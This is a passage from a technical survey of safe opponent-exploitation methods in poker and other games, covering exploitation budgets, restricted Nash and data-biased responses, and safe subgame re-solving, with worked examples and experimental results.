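Risking the expected winnings nearly doubled the income from the random opponent. It added less than 0.002 per hand against the sophisticated opponent, whose smaller mistakes left little to risk. It still helped against the dynamic opponent, whose switch to a best response could win back only the expected winnings accumulated so far. Saving those winnings for the end did slightly worse against the dynamic opponent than never exploiting, and Jeary and Turrini note that the original version of this algorithm had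 the same weakness.

In a second game, with the usual three cards but four bet sizes, the same ranking held against the random opponent. Winnings rose from 0.239 per hand with the starting strategy to 0.583 when the player risked the expected winnings. These games are tiny, and a random player is much weaker than a poor human player, so the results show that the methods can work but not how much they would earn in real poker.

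### Players with only an approximate equilibrium

All three of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy. A player whose strategy is at all exploitable cannot start, because the budget begins at zero and a zero budget permits only unexploitable strategies. Jeary and Turrini lower the required payoff from the value v to v′, the worst-case payoff of the player's starting strategy. They call a method prime-safe if it guarantees at least v′ per round. The budget then changes by the expected payoff minus v′, and the original proof still holds.

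They tested this by solving smaller versions of the six-card game and mapping the results back to the full deck. The crudest starting strategy came from a three-card game and had a floor of −0.0978. On its own, it won 0.0356 per hand from the random opponent. With the budget method added, it won 0.4813, more than the 0.2701 that the much sounder starting strategy won with the same method.

The lower floor explains this odd result. Measured against v′, any reply by the opponent except the most damaging one counts as a gift, so the budget grows quickly and allows riskier exploitation. But the guarantee is weaker, because over 1,000 hands the three-card strategy's floor is about 37 units below the full-game strategy's, and an opponent who knew the method could in principle win that difference.

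Prime-safety therefore guarantees only as much as the player's starting strategy does. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who starts with the strategy of always playing Rock has a floor of −1, so every strategy is prime-safe, since nobody can lose more than one point per round. Jeary and Turrini also claim that two of the methods bring significant benefits against every class of opponent, but their results are less uniform. For example, when starting from a four-card strategy, the player who risked expected winnings earned −0.0619 against the near-equilibrium opponent, no better than the −0.0612 that the same strategy earned without exploitation.

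### Accepting a very small loss

The impossibility result for rock-paper-scissors depends on a guarantee that allows no expected loss. Safe Policy Selection, an earlier algorithm that Jeary and Turrini describe, adds a small allowance to the budget in each round, such as β/t in round t. They object that it is proven safe only as the number of rounds goes to infinity. But the total expected loss over any finite match cannot exceed the sum of the allowances, which for β = 1 is less than ten points over 10,000 rounds. Accepting this possible loss lets the player exploit an opponent who never makes a gift.

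Work on online learning pursues the same goal by limiting regret, which is how much more the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned over the match. A low-regret player does nearly as well as a best response to the opponent's average play, but ordinary low-regret methods may lose a growing total against a strong opponent while they learn. An equilibrium player avoids that loss but may have large regret. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) addresses this conflict between minimising regret and minimax play, which is equilibrium play in a zero-sum game. It cites *Exploiting Easy Data in Online Optimization*, by Sani, Neu and Lazaric (2014), whose approach shows how a player can get most of the benefits of both.

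In a simplified form, the player combines an equilibrium strategy with any exploiting strategy. The equilibrium strategy has a fixed weight of 1 − η, for a small number η, and the exploiting strategy has a weight w that starts at η. In each round, the player uses the exploiting strategy with probability p = w/(w + 1 − η). The player then multiplies w by 1 + ηr, where r is the amount by which the exploiting strategy would have outscored the equilibrium strategy against the opponent's action, on a scale from −1 to 1.

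Let G be the player's total expected gain over pure equilibrium play, that is, the sum of p·r over all rounds. The combined weight starts at 1, and each round multiplies it by 1 + ηpr. Because ln(1 + x) is never more than x, the logarithm of the final combined weight is at most ηG. That weight can't fall below the fixed part, 1 − η, or below the final w. For η up to 1/2, these two facts give two lower limits on G:

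G ≥ ln(1 − η)/η

G ≥ Σr − η·Σr² − ln(1/η)/η

The first limit bounds the worst-case loss. It is about −1 when η is small and never below −1.39, however long the match lasts. The second guarantees that the player keeps most of what the exploiting strategy would have earned. With η = √(ln T/T), the shortfall over T rounds is at most 1.5·√(T ln T), so the shortfall per round shrinks toward zero as T grows. If the exploiting strategy comes from a standard low-regret method, the combined player's regret per round does too.

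For a match of 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.03. If an opponent in plain rock-paper-scissors plays Rock 40 per cent of the time and Paper and Scissors 30 per cent each, constant Paper would win about 1,000 points. A player who combines Paper with equal mixing in this way has an expected win of at least 670 points, and risks an expected loss of just over one point in total if the opponent is a perfect adversary. Strict safety would require the player to give up all 670 points to avoid that loss.

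The bounds assume that the player has an equilibrium strategy and, after each round, can tell how both strategies would have done. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's action reveals this. A player who sees only their own payoff has a harder task, because they can learn about an action only by trying it, and the equilibrium strategy may never include it. In Kuhn poker, a first player who follows the equilibrium strategy with γ = 0 never bets, so they never learn how the second player responds to a bet.

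*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) deals with exploration of this kind in games with hidden information. The program starts from a blueprint, a precomputed strategy with a known worst-case payoff, and may switch to any plan whose own worst case is at most ρ lower. This limit also covers plans that the program plays only to learn about the opponent. Unlike a budget of expected winnings, the limit does not depend on earlier gifts. It applies to each hand separately, so over 1,000 hands the worst-case total can be up to 1,000ρ lower than the blueprint's.

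### Do the guarantees help in large games?

All these guarantees, like that of equilibrium play, are about averages. If the standard deviation is five big blinds per hand of hold'em, the total over 1,000 hands has a standard deviation of about 158 big blinds, so a safe player can easily lose such a match by 100. This matters most to someone who plays only a short match or cares more about avoiding a large loss than about the average.

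Large games pose a more serious problem. In no-limit hold'em, the value of the game is zero over a pair of hands with the seats reversed, but a player has no strategy that guarantees this value and no way to measure the exploitability of a proposed counter-strategy. A safety budget requires an upper bound on exploitability, and local best response gives only a lower bound. A program that relied on the lower bound could approve a counter-strategy whose worst-case loss was many times the budget.

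Jeary and Turrini consider their method feasible for no-limit hold'em, but the fast best-response calculation they cite made exact results practical for limit hold'em, not the no-limit game. Prime-safety does not require an exact equilibrium, but it does require the exact worst case of the starting strategy. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) also measures the worst case of each candidate strategy by computing an exact best response in the original game, and considers only games small enough for this. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) calls the traditional standard "overly rigorous" for complex games and requires only that exploitation not make a program more exploitable than it would otherwise be.

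Even with unlimited computing power, the rule for hidden cards would make the budget grow very slowly in hold'em, which has 1,326 possible two-card starting hands. Suppose that an opponent misplays every one of them before the first public cards appear, losing 50 thousandths of a big blind (50 mbb) each time to an equilibrium player. A showdown reveals the mistake with only one starting hand, and under the rule the player must assume that the opponent plays the other 1,325 perfectly. Each showdown therefore adds about 0.04 mbb to the budget. The player would need more than 13,000 showdowns before it could risk one hand of a counter-strategy with an exploitability of 500 mbb/game, although it really gains 500 mbb from the opponent's mistakes in ten hands.

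## Experiments with counter-strategies in limit hold'em

Before anyone had worked out budgets of expected winnings, researchers at the University of Alberta took a more practical approach to exploitation. They let a program risk a limited loss on every hand and measured how much more it then won from opponents it had observed. They published two sets of experiments on two-player limit hold'em, in 2007 and 2009, and both used strategies computed in the abstraction that sorts cards into five groups at each stage.

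### Best responses to observed play

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson and colleagues began with the obvious method of observing an opponent, building a model of it and playing a best response to the model. The opponents were seven poker programs with fixed strategies. To model a program, the researchers had it play against a trivial player that called and raised with equal probability. This kept most hands going, so the program had to act in a wide range of situations. The researchers could see the program's private cards, and for each situation in the abstract game they counted how often it folded, called and raised. They used these frequencies as the model's probabilities and assumed that the program would call where they had no observations. They typically used 5 million hands, but one million were enough for a reasonable response.

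The seven programs varied widely in quality. PsOpti4 and PsOpti6 together formed the program that won the 2006 computer poker competition. S1239, S1399 and S2298 were newer programs that approximated an equilibrium. A60 and A80 were failed attempts to build exploitative programs, with very large weaknesses. The researchers played each best response against all seven programs and against CFR5, a near-equilibrium strategy they computed in the same abstraction. The table gives winnings in mb/h, accurate to about 2 mb/h, or 20 mb/h in matches involving PsOpti4 or PsOpti6.

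| Program modelled | CFR5 wins from it | Best response wins from it | Best response's worst result against another program |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −231 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | −97 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −701 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −557 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | −89 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −109 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | −50 |

Every best response won more from its intended opponent than CFR5 did. The response to A60 won 2,170 mb/h, almost three times what a player loses by folding every hand, while CFR5 won only 93 mb/h against A60. An equilibrium strategy can therefore win only a small fraction of what it is possible to win from a very weak opponent.

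The best responses did badly against the other programs. The response to A60 lost to all seven of its other opponents, including 442 mb/h to PsOpti4 and 620 to CFR5. A60 was a terrible player, but the best responses to the other six programs all lost to it. CFR5 lost to none of its opponents. The best responses lost because each was designed only to beat the program it modelled, with no protection against other strategies. If the modelled program folds too often, for example, the best response may bluff with almost any hand, and an opponent who calls more often will profit from those bluffs.

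Even a small difference between opponents reduced a best response's winnings. S1239 and S1399 came from the same algorithm and abstraction, and differed only in how long the algorithm had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 mb/h against S1239, about 30 per cent less than the 106 mb/h won by the best response to S1239.

### The best response within a limit on risk

A player who doubts the model can limit the possible damage in advance. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed choosing, among all ε-safe strategies, the one that earns the most against the model. This is the ε-safe best response:

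maximize u₁(σ₁, model) over all σ₁ with ex(σ₁) ≤ ε

The four-action version of rock-paper-scissors shows why this is better than randomizing between equilibrium and best response. The opponent again plays Rock 40 per cent of the time, Paper 30 per cent, Scissors 20 per cent and the losing action T 10 per cent. A player who accepts an exploitability of 1/3 does best by playing Paper two-thirds of the time, Rock one-third and Scissors never.

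| Strategy | Exploitability | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mixing | 0 | 0.10 |
| Always Paper one time in three, otherwise equal mixing | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| Paper 2/3, Rock 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.20 |
| Always Paper | 1 | 0.30 |

The 1/3-safe best response gets half the possible gain over equal mixing with a third of the risk. It does so by never playing Scissors, the worst action against an opponent who favours Rock, and by playing Rock often enough to limit losses when the opponent plays Scissors.

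A computer can find this strategy in rock-paper-scissors by linear programming. McCracken and Bowling tested their method only in that game and left larger games to future research. Johanson and colleagues said the calculation was infeasible even for moderately sized games, so they looked for an indirect way to find the same strategies.

### Restricted Nash responses

Their solution was to find an equilibrium of a modified game. Before each hand, a hidden random draw decides how the opponent will play. With probability p, the opponent must follow the player's model of it for the whole hand. Otherwise, the opponent can play any strategy. For example, a player who has a model of an old version of a program, and expects the new version to play 75 per cent of hands in the same way, would set p to 0.75. The player's strategy in an equilibrium of this modified game is a restricted Nash response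 to the model. At p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response.

This approach is practical because an algorithm that finds equilibria needs little change to solve the modified game. Johanson and colleagues used counterfactual regret minimisation to compute each response in less than a day on one processor. They also proved that every restricted Nash response with p above zero is an ε-safe best response for some ε.

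The proof is short. If p = 1, the strategy is a best response to the model, so no ε-safe strategy can do better. For smaller p, let σ₁ be the restricted Nash response, m the model and ε the exploitability of σ₁. When the opponent is free, they choose the strategy τ that hurts σ₁ the most, since nothing they do then can change the result of the hands in which they must follow the model. Against τ, σ₁ therefore earns exactly v₁ − ε, and its average in the modified game is

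p · u₁(σ₁, m) + (1 − p)(v₁ − ε)

Now take any other ε-safe strategy σ₁′. It earns at least v₁ − ε against τ, so its average in the modified game is at least

p · u₁(σ₁′, m) + (1 − p)(v₁ − ε)

Because σ₁ is a best response to the opponent's combined strategy, the first average is at least as large as the second. Removing the common term and dividing by p gives u₁(σ₁, m) ≥ u₁(σ₁′, m), so no strategy with the same limit on exploitability earns more against the model.

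The player sets p rather than ε, and ε does not always change smoothly with p. In the four-action game, the restricted Nash response is equal mixing for any p below about 0.77. Between 0.77 and 0.87 it is the mixture of Paper and Rock in the table, and above 0.87 it is always Paper. In hold'em, the researchers computed responses for many values of p and plotted winnings from the model against exploitability.

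The curve of winnings against exploitability for ε-safe best responses is always concave, because a player can randomize between two strategies on it and get at least their average winnings with no more than their average exploitability. The experiments had to show how far the curve rises above the straight line produced by randomizing. For PsOpti4 and A80, it rose steeply at first and then flattened. The pure best responses had exploitabilities of several thousand mb/h, and a player could remove most of that exploitability while giving up only a small part of the winnings.

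### Results with a limit of 100 mb/h

Johanson and colleagues then repeated their tournament with restricted Nash responses, choosing p for each opponent so that the response's exploitability was close to 100 mb/h. The averages in the table cover all eight opponents. CFR5 averaged 56 mb/h against them.

| Program modelled | Restricted response wins from it | Worst result against another program | Average of the best response | Average of the restricted response |
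|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 85 | −23 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 234 | −28 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 582 | −45 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 293 | −29 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 111 | −20 | 3 | 59 |
| S1399 | 112 | −24 | −11 | 58 |
| S2298 | 31 | −11 | 2 | 54 |

The restricted response to A60 won 582 mb/h from A60, about a quarter of the best response's winnings but more than six times CFR5's. Its worst result was a loss of 45 mb/h, compared with 701 for the best response. All seven restricted responses did worst against CFR5.

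The response to A60 has the highest average, 78 mb/h, but almost all of that comes from its winnings against A60. Against the other seven opponents, it averaged less than 7 mb/h, while CFR5 averaged about 51. Limiting the risk greatly reduces the loss from choosing the wrong counter-strategy, but a player who expects A60 and meets another program still does worse on average than one who plays CFR5 against everyone.

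With restricted responses, small errors in the opponent model hardly mattered any more. The restricted responses to S1239 and S1399 each won 105 or 106 mb/h against the other program, about 6 mb/h less than the response designed for that program. Limiting risk makes the computation favour weaknesses that the two programs share over details specific to one of them.

The 100 mb/h limit applies only inside the abstraction. The results in the two tables come from the full game, where an opponent other than these eight might still win more than the limit.

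### Opponents outside the training set

In a real match, a player may not know which opponent model to use. Johanson and colleagues therefore built a program that used the UCB1 algorithm to choose among four counter-strategies, designed for PsOpti4, A80, S1399 and S2298. UCB1 favours the option with the best results so far but also gives some preference to options it has rarely tried. One version of the program chose among best responses and another among restricted Nash responses. Both played 1,000-hand matches against the four modelled programs and against BluffBot and Monash, two competition programs developed independently.

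Both versions won more on average than CFR5 against the four modelled programs. The version with best responses did so only because of its results against A80, and it did worse than CFR5 against the other three. The version with restricted responses won less from A80 but did not lose to any of the four.

BluffBot and Monash were a more realistic test because neither had contributed to any of the models. The best responses did poorly against them, but the restricted responses won more against them than CFR5 did. Some weaknesses are evidently common enough among poker programs that a player can exploit them without modeling the particular opponent. However, there were only two test opponents, and both came from the same early competition.

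### Too few observations

The proof about restricted Nash responses applies to winnings against the model, but a player wants to win against the actual opponent. Johanson and Bowling measured the difference in 2009. Their opponent, similar to a program named Orange, was overly aggressive but close to equilibrium. They computed its strategy for a version of poker that pays the winner 7 per cent extra, which encourages aggressive play. In ordinary poker it was exploitable for only 28 mb/h within the abstraction, so a player could win much less from it than from A60.

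With a model built from 1 million hands, raising p increased the winnings against the model but eventually reduced the winnings against Orange itself, because the counter-strategy was overfitting to accidental features of the data. With fewer than about 100,000 hands, raising p made the program both more exploitable and less successful against Orange, so that it did worse than an equilibrium strategy that ignored the data.

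The main model of Orange was built from its games against a player who never folded. When Johanson and Bowling instead used 1 million hands of Orange playing against itself, the data were useless for restricted Nash responses. In self-play, Orange never reaches situations that its own strategy avoids, and the model assumes by default that Orange always calls in them. A counter-strategy may then steer the game into these situations to profit from calls that Orange would never make.

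### Data-biased responses

A single value of p expresses the same confidence in every part of the model, but the evidence is uneven. A million hands contain a huge number of opening decisions and very few examples of any particular decision after the last public card. Johanson and Bowling therefore let the confidence vary from one situation to another. In their modified game, each time the opponent reaches an information set I, they must follow the model with probability P(I) and can otherwise do as they like:

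opponent's strategy at I = P(I) · model + (1 − P(I)) · free choice

The player's half of an equilibrium of this game is a data-biased response. P(I) depends on n, the number of times the researchers observed the opponent at I. Where n is zero, P(I) is also zero, so the player prepares for the worst possible opponent and needs no default assumption such as "always calls". A separate parameter sets the maximum confidence. With that maximum at 1, the four rules that the researchers tried give these values:

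| Rule | No observations | 1 observation | 5 observations | 20 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full confidence after one observation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full confidence after ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear increase up to ten | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Curve n/(1 + n) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The first rule removes the default assumption but still led to overfitting, so frequencies based on a handful of observations must also have been a cause. The other three rules avoided overfitting even at maximum confidence.

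Johanson and Bowling tested the linear rule on smaller samples. With 100 or 1,000 hands, it improved only slightly on equilibrium play, but it avoided the heavy losses seen with restricted Nash responses. When the maximum confidence was below 1, its strategies were only slightly more exploitable. The rule also gave useful results with self-play data, though data from the player who never folds gave better ones. Even with a million hands, no plotted response won more than 20 mb/h from Orange.

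The curved rule, whose general form is P(I) = n/(s + n) for some constant s, has a statistical justification. If we add s invented observations to the n real ones at every information set and let an adversary choose the actions in them, the resulting frequencies are exactly those available to the opponent in the modified game. A data-biased response with this rule therefore does as well as possible under the least favourable set of prior beliefs worth at most s observations each.

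The theorem that supports restricted Nash responses does not cover data-biased responses. Its proof assumes that the opponent's free choices have no effect on the hands in which the opponent follows the model. With data-biased responses, a new draw at every decision determines whether the opponent must follow the model, so a free choice early in the hand affects whether later decisions arise at all. If the model were exactly right, a restricted Nash response would be at least as good for the same exploitability, so the advantage of data-biased responses comes entirely from the errors in real models.

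### Learning during a match

The Alberta researchers collected their data and computed each response before play. *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) presents Deviation-Based Best Response, a method meant to start with no information about the opponent and adapt within one match of 3,000 hands. The method also works without seeing the opponent's private cards.

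The program plays a near-equilibrium strategy for the first 1,000 hands and records how often the opponent takes each action at each public point in the betting. It combines these counts with five imaginary observations of equilibrium play. If the equilibrium strategy raises half the time in some situation and the opponent has raised 5 times out of 20, the estimated raising rate is (2.5 + 5)/(5 + 20), or 30 per cent. If the program has never observed the situation, the estimate stays at the equilibrium rate.

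This estimate doesn't show which hands the opponent raises with. The program assumes that an opponent who raises 30 per cent of the time instead of 50 still raises with the strongest hands and has dropped the weakest. It starts with the equilibrium strategy, ranks hands by how often that strategy raises with them, and removes raises from the lowest-ranked hands until the overall frequency matches the estimate. This is a cautious guess because it assumes the opponent chooses hands sensibly. The program then plays a full best response to the resulting model, and updates both every 50 hands played.

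Ganzfried and Sandholm compared this program with GS5, the near-equilibrium strategy it used for its first 1,000 hands. Four of the opponents followed trivial rules. GUS2, Dr. Sahbak and Tommybot were competition entrants, selected because they had finished with the worst results. The table gives winnings in mb/h over the whole match, with standard errors of at most 44.

| Opponent | GS5 | Adaptive program |
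|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 854 | 1,769 |
| Always folds | 646 | 719 |
| Always calls | 582 | 930 |
| Always raises | 791 | 1,391 |
| GUS2 | 636 | 807 |
| Dr. Sahbak | 665 | 1,156 |
| Tommybot | 552 | 1,054 |

The adaptive program won more than GS5 did from all seven opponents, even though it played GS5's strategy for a third of each match. Its advantage was smallest against the player that always folds, from which nobody can win more than 750 mb/h on average. It won nearly twice as much as GS5 from Tommybot, which lost over 500 mb/h to GS5.

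Against GUS2 and the player who always raises, average winnings fell for several hundred hands after the switch, then began to climb. GS5 rarely uses some betting sequences, so the first 1,000 hands contained almost no information about how these opponents responded to them. In hand 1,006 against the player who always raises, the adaptive program held a ten-high after the last public card and raised repeatedly as a bluff. Its model had almost no relevant observations, so it predicted that the opponent would fold weak hands as an equilibrium player would. The opponent never folded, and the program lost a large pot. Further hands of this kind gradually corrected the model.

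The method sets no limit on exploitability, and Ganzfried and Sandholm warn that a strong opponent might take advantage of this. They suggest exploiting an opponent only while the program's win rate stays above some threshold. That would keep the program in equilibrium play against most strong opponents. Unlike a budget of expected winnings, however, the threshold guarantees nothing, because a patient opponent could lose on purpose at first to raise the program's win rate.

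### How many hands a model needs

The number of hands needed to exploit an opponent depends on how large the opponent's mistakes are and how much the model assumes. Ganzfried and Sandholm's program needed one or two thousand hands to profit from opponents who were already losing over 500 mb/h to equilibrium play. Johanson and Bowling needed about 100,000 before restricted Nash responses became useful against an opponent with a weakness of 28 mb/h. A person playing 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day would need about six weeks to play 100,000 hands, and nearly six years to play the 5 million used for each of the 2007 models.

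The Alberta figures also depend on information that a player wouldn't normally have. The researchers saw both players' cards in every hand, but a real opponent who folds does not show them. The opponents also kept the same strategy throughout. An opponent that changed strategy after losing would make the older observations misleading and could start to exploit the counter-strategy. The restricted Nash responses, with an exploitability of 100 mb/h, carry that risk in every hand, so they are not strictly safe over a whole match.

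Ganzfried showed in 2025 that hidden cards can cause difficulties even when the opponent never changes strategy. A common modelling method draws a few possible strategies at random before play and weights them by how well they fit the observations. If the opponent's true strategy is not among them, the model may never approach it, however long the match lasts. For example, if an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays Rock 80 per cent of the time and none of the sampled strategies plays it more than 50 per cent of the time, no weighted average of them can exceed 50 per cent.

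His alternative searches all strategies for the one that best fits the prior assumptions and the observed play, including hands in which the opponent's card stayed hidden. He tested it in Kuhn poker against 100 random opponents for 3,000 hands each. By the end, it was earning 0.573 units per hand, close to the 0.576 of a perfect best response. The methods based on ten sampled strategies earned between 0.537 and 0.557, and the best equilibrium strategy for each opponent earned 0.173. The opponents came from the same distribution that the methods assumed, which made the task easier. Ganzfried proves that the estimate approaches the true strategy only if the observations are enough to distinguish different strategies and every relevant decision keeps occurring. An exploitative player may stop reaching some situations and so learn nothing more about how the opponent plays them.

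The trade-off between winnings and risk also appears in games other than hold'em. In *MCRNR*, Ponsen, Lanctot and de Jong computed restricted Nash responses by sampling parts of the game tree. They tested the method in Goofspiel, Bluff (a dice-bidding game), Leduc hold'em and a one-card poker game with a 500-card deck. With perfect models of the opponents, values of p between 0.5 and 0.8 gave a noticeable gain for a small increase in exploitability. In every game except Bluff, the last step from p = 0.97 to a pure best response (p = 1) had a large effect on the trade-off. A player with an imperfect model has the most reason to avoid that step, because p = 1 leaves no allowance for errors in the model.

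## Exploiting an opponent through search during play

A restricted Nash response covers the whole game, so a program has to recompute all of it whenever its opponent model changes. That took up to a day in a small abstraction of limit hold'em, and no-limit hold'em is vastly larger. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* tests the calculation in Flop hold'em, a short form of hold'em that ends after the betting on the first three public cards. The calculation did not converge with 10 seconds of processor time per round. With about 190 seconds, the resulting strategy won roughly as much as a method that searched only part of the game, but it was far more exploitable.

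The faster method is a form of subgame solving. The program computes a blueprint strategy for the whole game before play begins. When a hand reaches a certain point, the program solves the rest in finer detail and plays that solution instead of the blueprint. DeepStack and Libratus used such searches to get closer to equilibrium. A program can also aim the search at an opponent's weaknesses, but it first needs a way to avoid accidentally making itself more exploitable.

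### Re-solving part of a game safely

To analyse a position, a poker program has to consider every pair of private cards the opponent may hold and how likely each pair is. The simplest approach, which researchers call unsafe re-solving, estimates these probabilities by assuming that the opponent has followed the blueprint.

This simplified example from *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) shows what can go wrong. The opponent secretly chooses A or B, which stand for two hands they might continue with. The program then chooses heads or tails. The table gives the opponent's winnings.

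| Opponent's choice | Program chooses heads | Program chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |

If the program chooses heads with probability x, the opponent earns an average of 2x by choosing A and 2 − x by choosing B. At equilibrium, x = 2/3, both choices earn the opponent 4/3, and the opponent chooses A one time in three. If the program re-solves its own decision while treating the opponent's probabilities as fixed, the opponent's average is 4/3 for every value of x, so the program might settle on always choosing tails. An opponent who noticed could choose B every time and earn 2.

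The standard safety device lets the opponent take the value their holding had under the old strategy instead of entering the re-solved subgame. In the example, both old values are 4/3. If the program moves x below 2/3, the opponent enters with B and takes the old value with A. If it moves x above 2/3, the opponent does the reverse. Only x = 2/3 prevents the opponent from gaining.

In general, let c(h) be the most a perfect opponent can earn from this point with holding h. Re-solving is safe if

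c_new(h) ≤ c_old(h) for every holding h

This condition protects the program over the whole hand, which can be shown by working backwards from the subgame. None of the opponent's options at earlier decisions has become more valuable, and the probabilities of the program's earlier actions and of the cards dealt are unchanged. A perfect opponent can therefore expect to win no more from the hand than they did against the blueprint.

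A variant called max-margin re-solving goes further by subtracting the old values and letting the opponent choose which holding to enter with. The program must therefore maximize its smallest improvement across all holdings.

### Adding an opponent model

An opponent model gives the program better estimates of what the opponent holds. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and bets 90 per cent of strong hands and 30 per cent of weak ones. After a bet, the probability of a strong hand is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent, so the program can concentrate on doing well against strong hands.

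In the example, suppose the model predicts that the opponent chooses A two times in three. The opponent's average winnings are x + 2/3, which the program minimizes by always choosing tails. This cuts the opponent's winnings from 4/3 to 2/3, but an opponent who switched to B would earn 2. Compared with equilibrium play, the program gains 2/3 if the model is right and loses 2/3 in the worst case.

### Safe Exploitation Search

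*Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* introduces a method called Safe Exploitation Search, which combines the two goals with a weight α between 0 and 1. The program maximizes

α · (average improvement, weighted by the model's probabilities) + (1 − α) · (smallest improvement for any holding)

Improvement here means how much the new strategy reduces what a perfect opponent can earn with a holding, compared with that holding's value under the blueprint. At α = 0, the method is max-margin re-solving. At α = 1, the program relies entirely on the model's estimate of the opponent's holdings. In the example, the program plays the equilibrium strategy when α is below 1/2 and always chooses tails when α is above 1/2.

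The paper proves that the new strategy's exploitability is at most that of the least exploitable strategy obtainable by changing only the subgames, plus

2Δ / (1 − (2τ + 1)α)

Δ measures the error in the blueprint's values. τ is the largest proportional difference between the model's probability for a holding and an equilibrium opponent's. The theorem applies only while (2τ + 1)α is less than 1. In the example, an equilibrium opponent chooses A with probability 1/3 and the model assigns it 2/3, so τ = 1 and the theorem covers only α below 1/3. Milec and colleagues criticise the bound for this restriction. A very weak opponent usually plays far from equilibrium, so the guarantee tends not to apply against the opponents who can be exploited most.

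The experiments tested the method in Leduc hold'em and Flop hold'em. Each opponent played a near-equilibrium strategy with the action probabilities randomly altered at 30 or 70 per cent of its decisions. Even the opponents with 70 per cent altered were strong players, with an average distance from the near-equilibrium strategy of 0.132, compared with 1.036 for random play.

One experiment compared the method with a search that assumed the opponent would also follow the model for the rest of the hand. Thirty per cent of the opponent's decisions were altered, and the model contained some error.

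| Weight on the model | Exploitability, holdings only | Winnings, holdings only | Exploitability, whole model | Winnings, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4 | 5.2 | 29.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.3 | 28.1 | 6.2 | 34.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 42.0 | 6.0 | 134.4 | −27.2 |
| 1 | 55.1 | 3.3 | 981.5 | −88.9 |

Safe Exploitation Search, which uses only the holdings, increased winnings by about a fifth at a weight of 0.3. The search that used the whole model did worse as the weight rose, and at full weight it lost heavily to the opponent it was meant to exploit. The weights are not exactly equivalent in the two methods, but no setting of the whole-model search matched the best results of Safe Exploitation Search.

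### Restricted Nash responses with limited search

A program that models only the opponent's holdings is also limited in what it can exploit. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, for example, the opponent holds nothing hidden at the start of a round, so such a program gains nothing from someone who always plays Rock. Milec and colleagues therefore also use the opponent's predicted actions. Their method, continual depth-limited restricted Nash response, computes the restricted Nash response a few moves at a time. Where each search stops, a value function estimates what every holding is worth if both players follow an equilibrium from then on.

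They found that the usual safety devices don't work for this purpose. The devices can check that a strategy has not become worse, but a restricted Nash response allows some risk by design, so the program has to measure how much worse its strategy has become. In one of their examples, the opponent sees whether a coin is red or green and secretly turns it heads or tails up. The program then decides whether to play or quit. Quitting is worth zero, and playing loses 3 on average to a perfect opponent. The device that offers old values puts the loss at 3.5, because it counts both ways of turning the red coin even though the opponent can use only one. The max-margin device puts it at 2, because it counts only the most damaging position.

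Milec and colleagues' solution is to keep the earlier part of the hand in the calculation, so that the opponent can still change the decisions that led to the subgame. Each search is then larger than the one before, and the total work grows with the square of the game's length. They consider this practical for poker but not for long games such as Stratego.

The method has a simple limit on risk. Let G be the program's gain over the value of the game against the model, and E its exploitability. In the modified game, the opponent follows the model with probability p and plays freely otherwise. The program could always use an equilibrium strategy there, so its best result is at least the value v:

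p(v + G) + (1 − p)(v − E) ≥ v

Rearranging gives E ≤ G · p/(1 − p). At p = 0.5, the program risks no more than it would gain if the model were right, and at p = 0.9 it risks at most nine times that gain. The heads-or-tails example reaches this bound, since the program starts to choose tails at p = 0.5, where the gain and the exploitability are both 2/3. In the version with limited search, errors in the value function and in the solution add to the bound.

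In Leduc hold'em, Milec and colleagues tested the method against strategies produced by stopping counterfactual regret minimisation early. At p = 0.5, exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain. The method could win more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy while staying almost unexploitable, whereas Safe Exploitation Search won only slightly more than that equilibrium strategy. The program had an exact model of its opponent in these tests, so it gained from using all of it. A program with a poor model is safer using less, which is consistent with the heavy losses from trusting the whole model in the earlier experiment.

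The same team also tested a version with p = 1 in full no-limit hold'em against Slumbot, whose developer gave them its strategy. The program considered only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and going all in. It won 1,774 mbb/game, with a 95 per cent margin of 137, which is more than twice what Slumbot would have lost by folding every hand. Local best response won 1,388 mbb/game. Because p was 1, the program had no protection against other opponents, so the test shows how much an exact model is worth but provides little evidence about safe exploitation at this scale.

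### Requiring only that the program get no worse

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* takes a different approach to safety, calling a method adaptation safe if, for any blueprint, the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. Suppose a program's blueprint for rock-paper-scissors plays Rock 1/4 of the time, Paper 1/2 of the time and Scissors 1/4 of the time. Against an opponent who always plays Scissors, it loses an average of 1/4 of a point per round. If it switches to Rock 1/2, Paper 1/4 and Scissors 1/4, it wins an average of 1/4 of a point per round. Both strategies have an exploitability of 1/4, so the switch meets the condition for adaptation safety.

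The paper's algorithm, OX-Search, maximizes the average improvement against the model's estimate of the opponent's holdings, while requiring that no holding become more valuable to a perfect opponent. This requirement is stricter than the definition. If a subgame starts after the opponent has secretly chosen Rock, Paper or Scissors, the values of the three choices always add up to zero, so lowering the value of Scissors raises the value of at least one other choice. OX-Search therefore could not make the switch in the paper's example.

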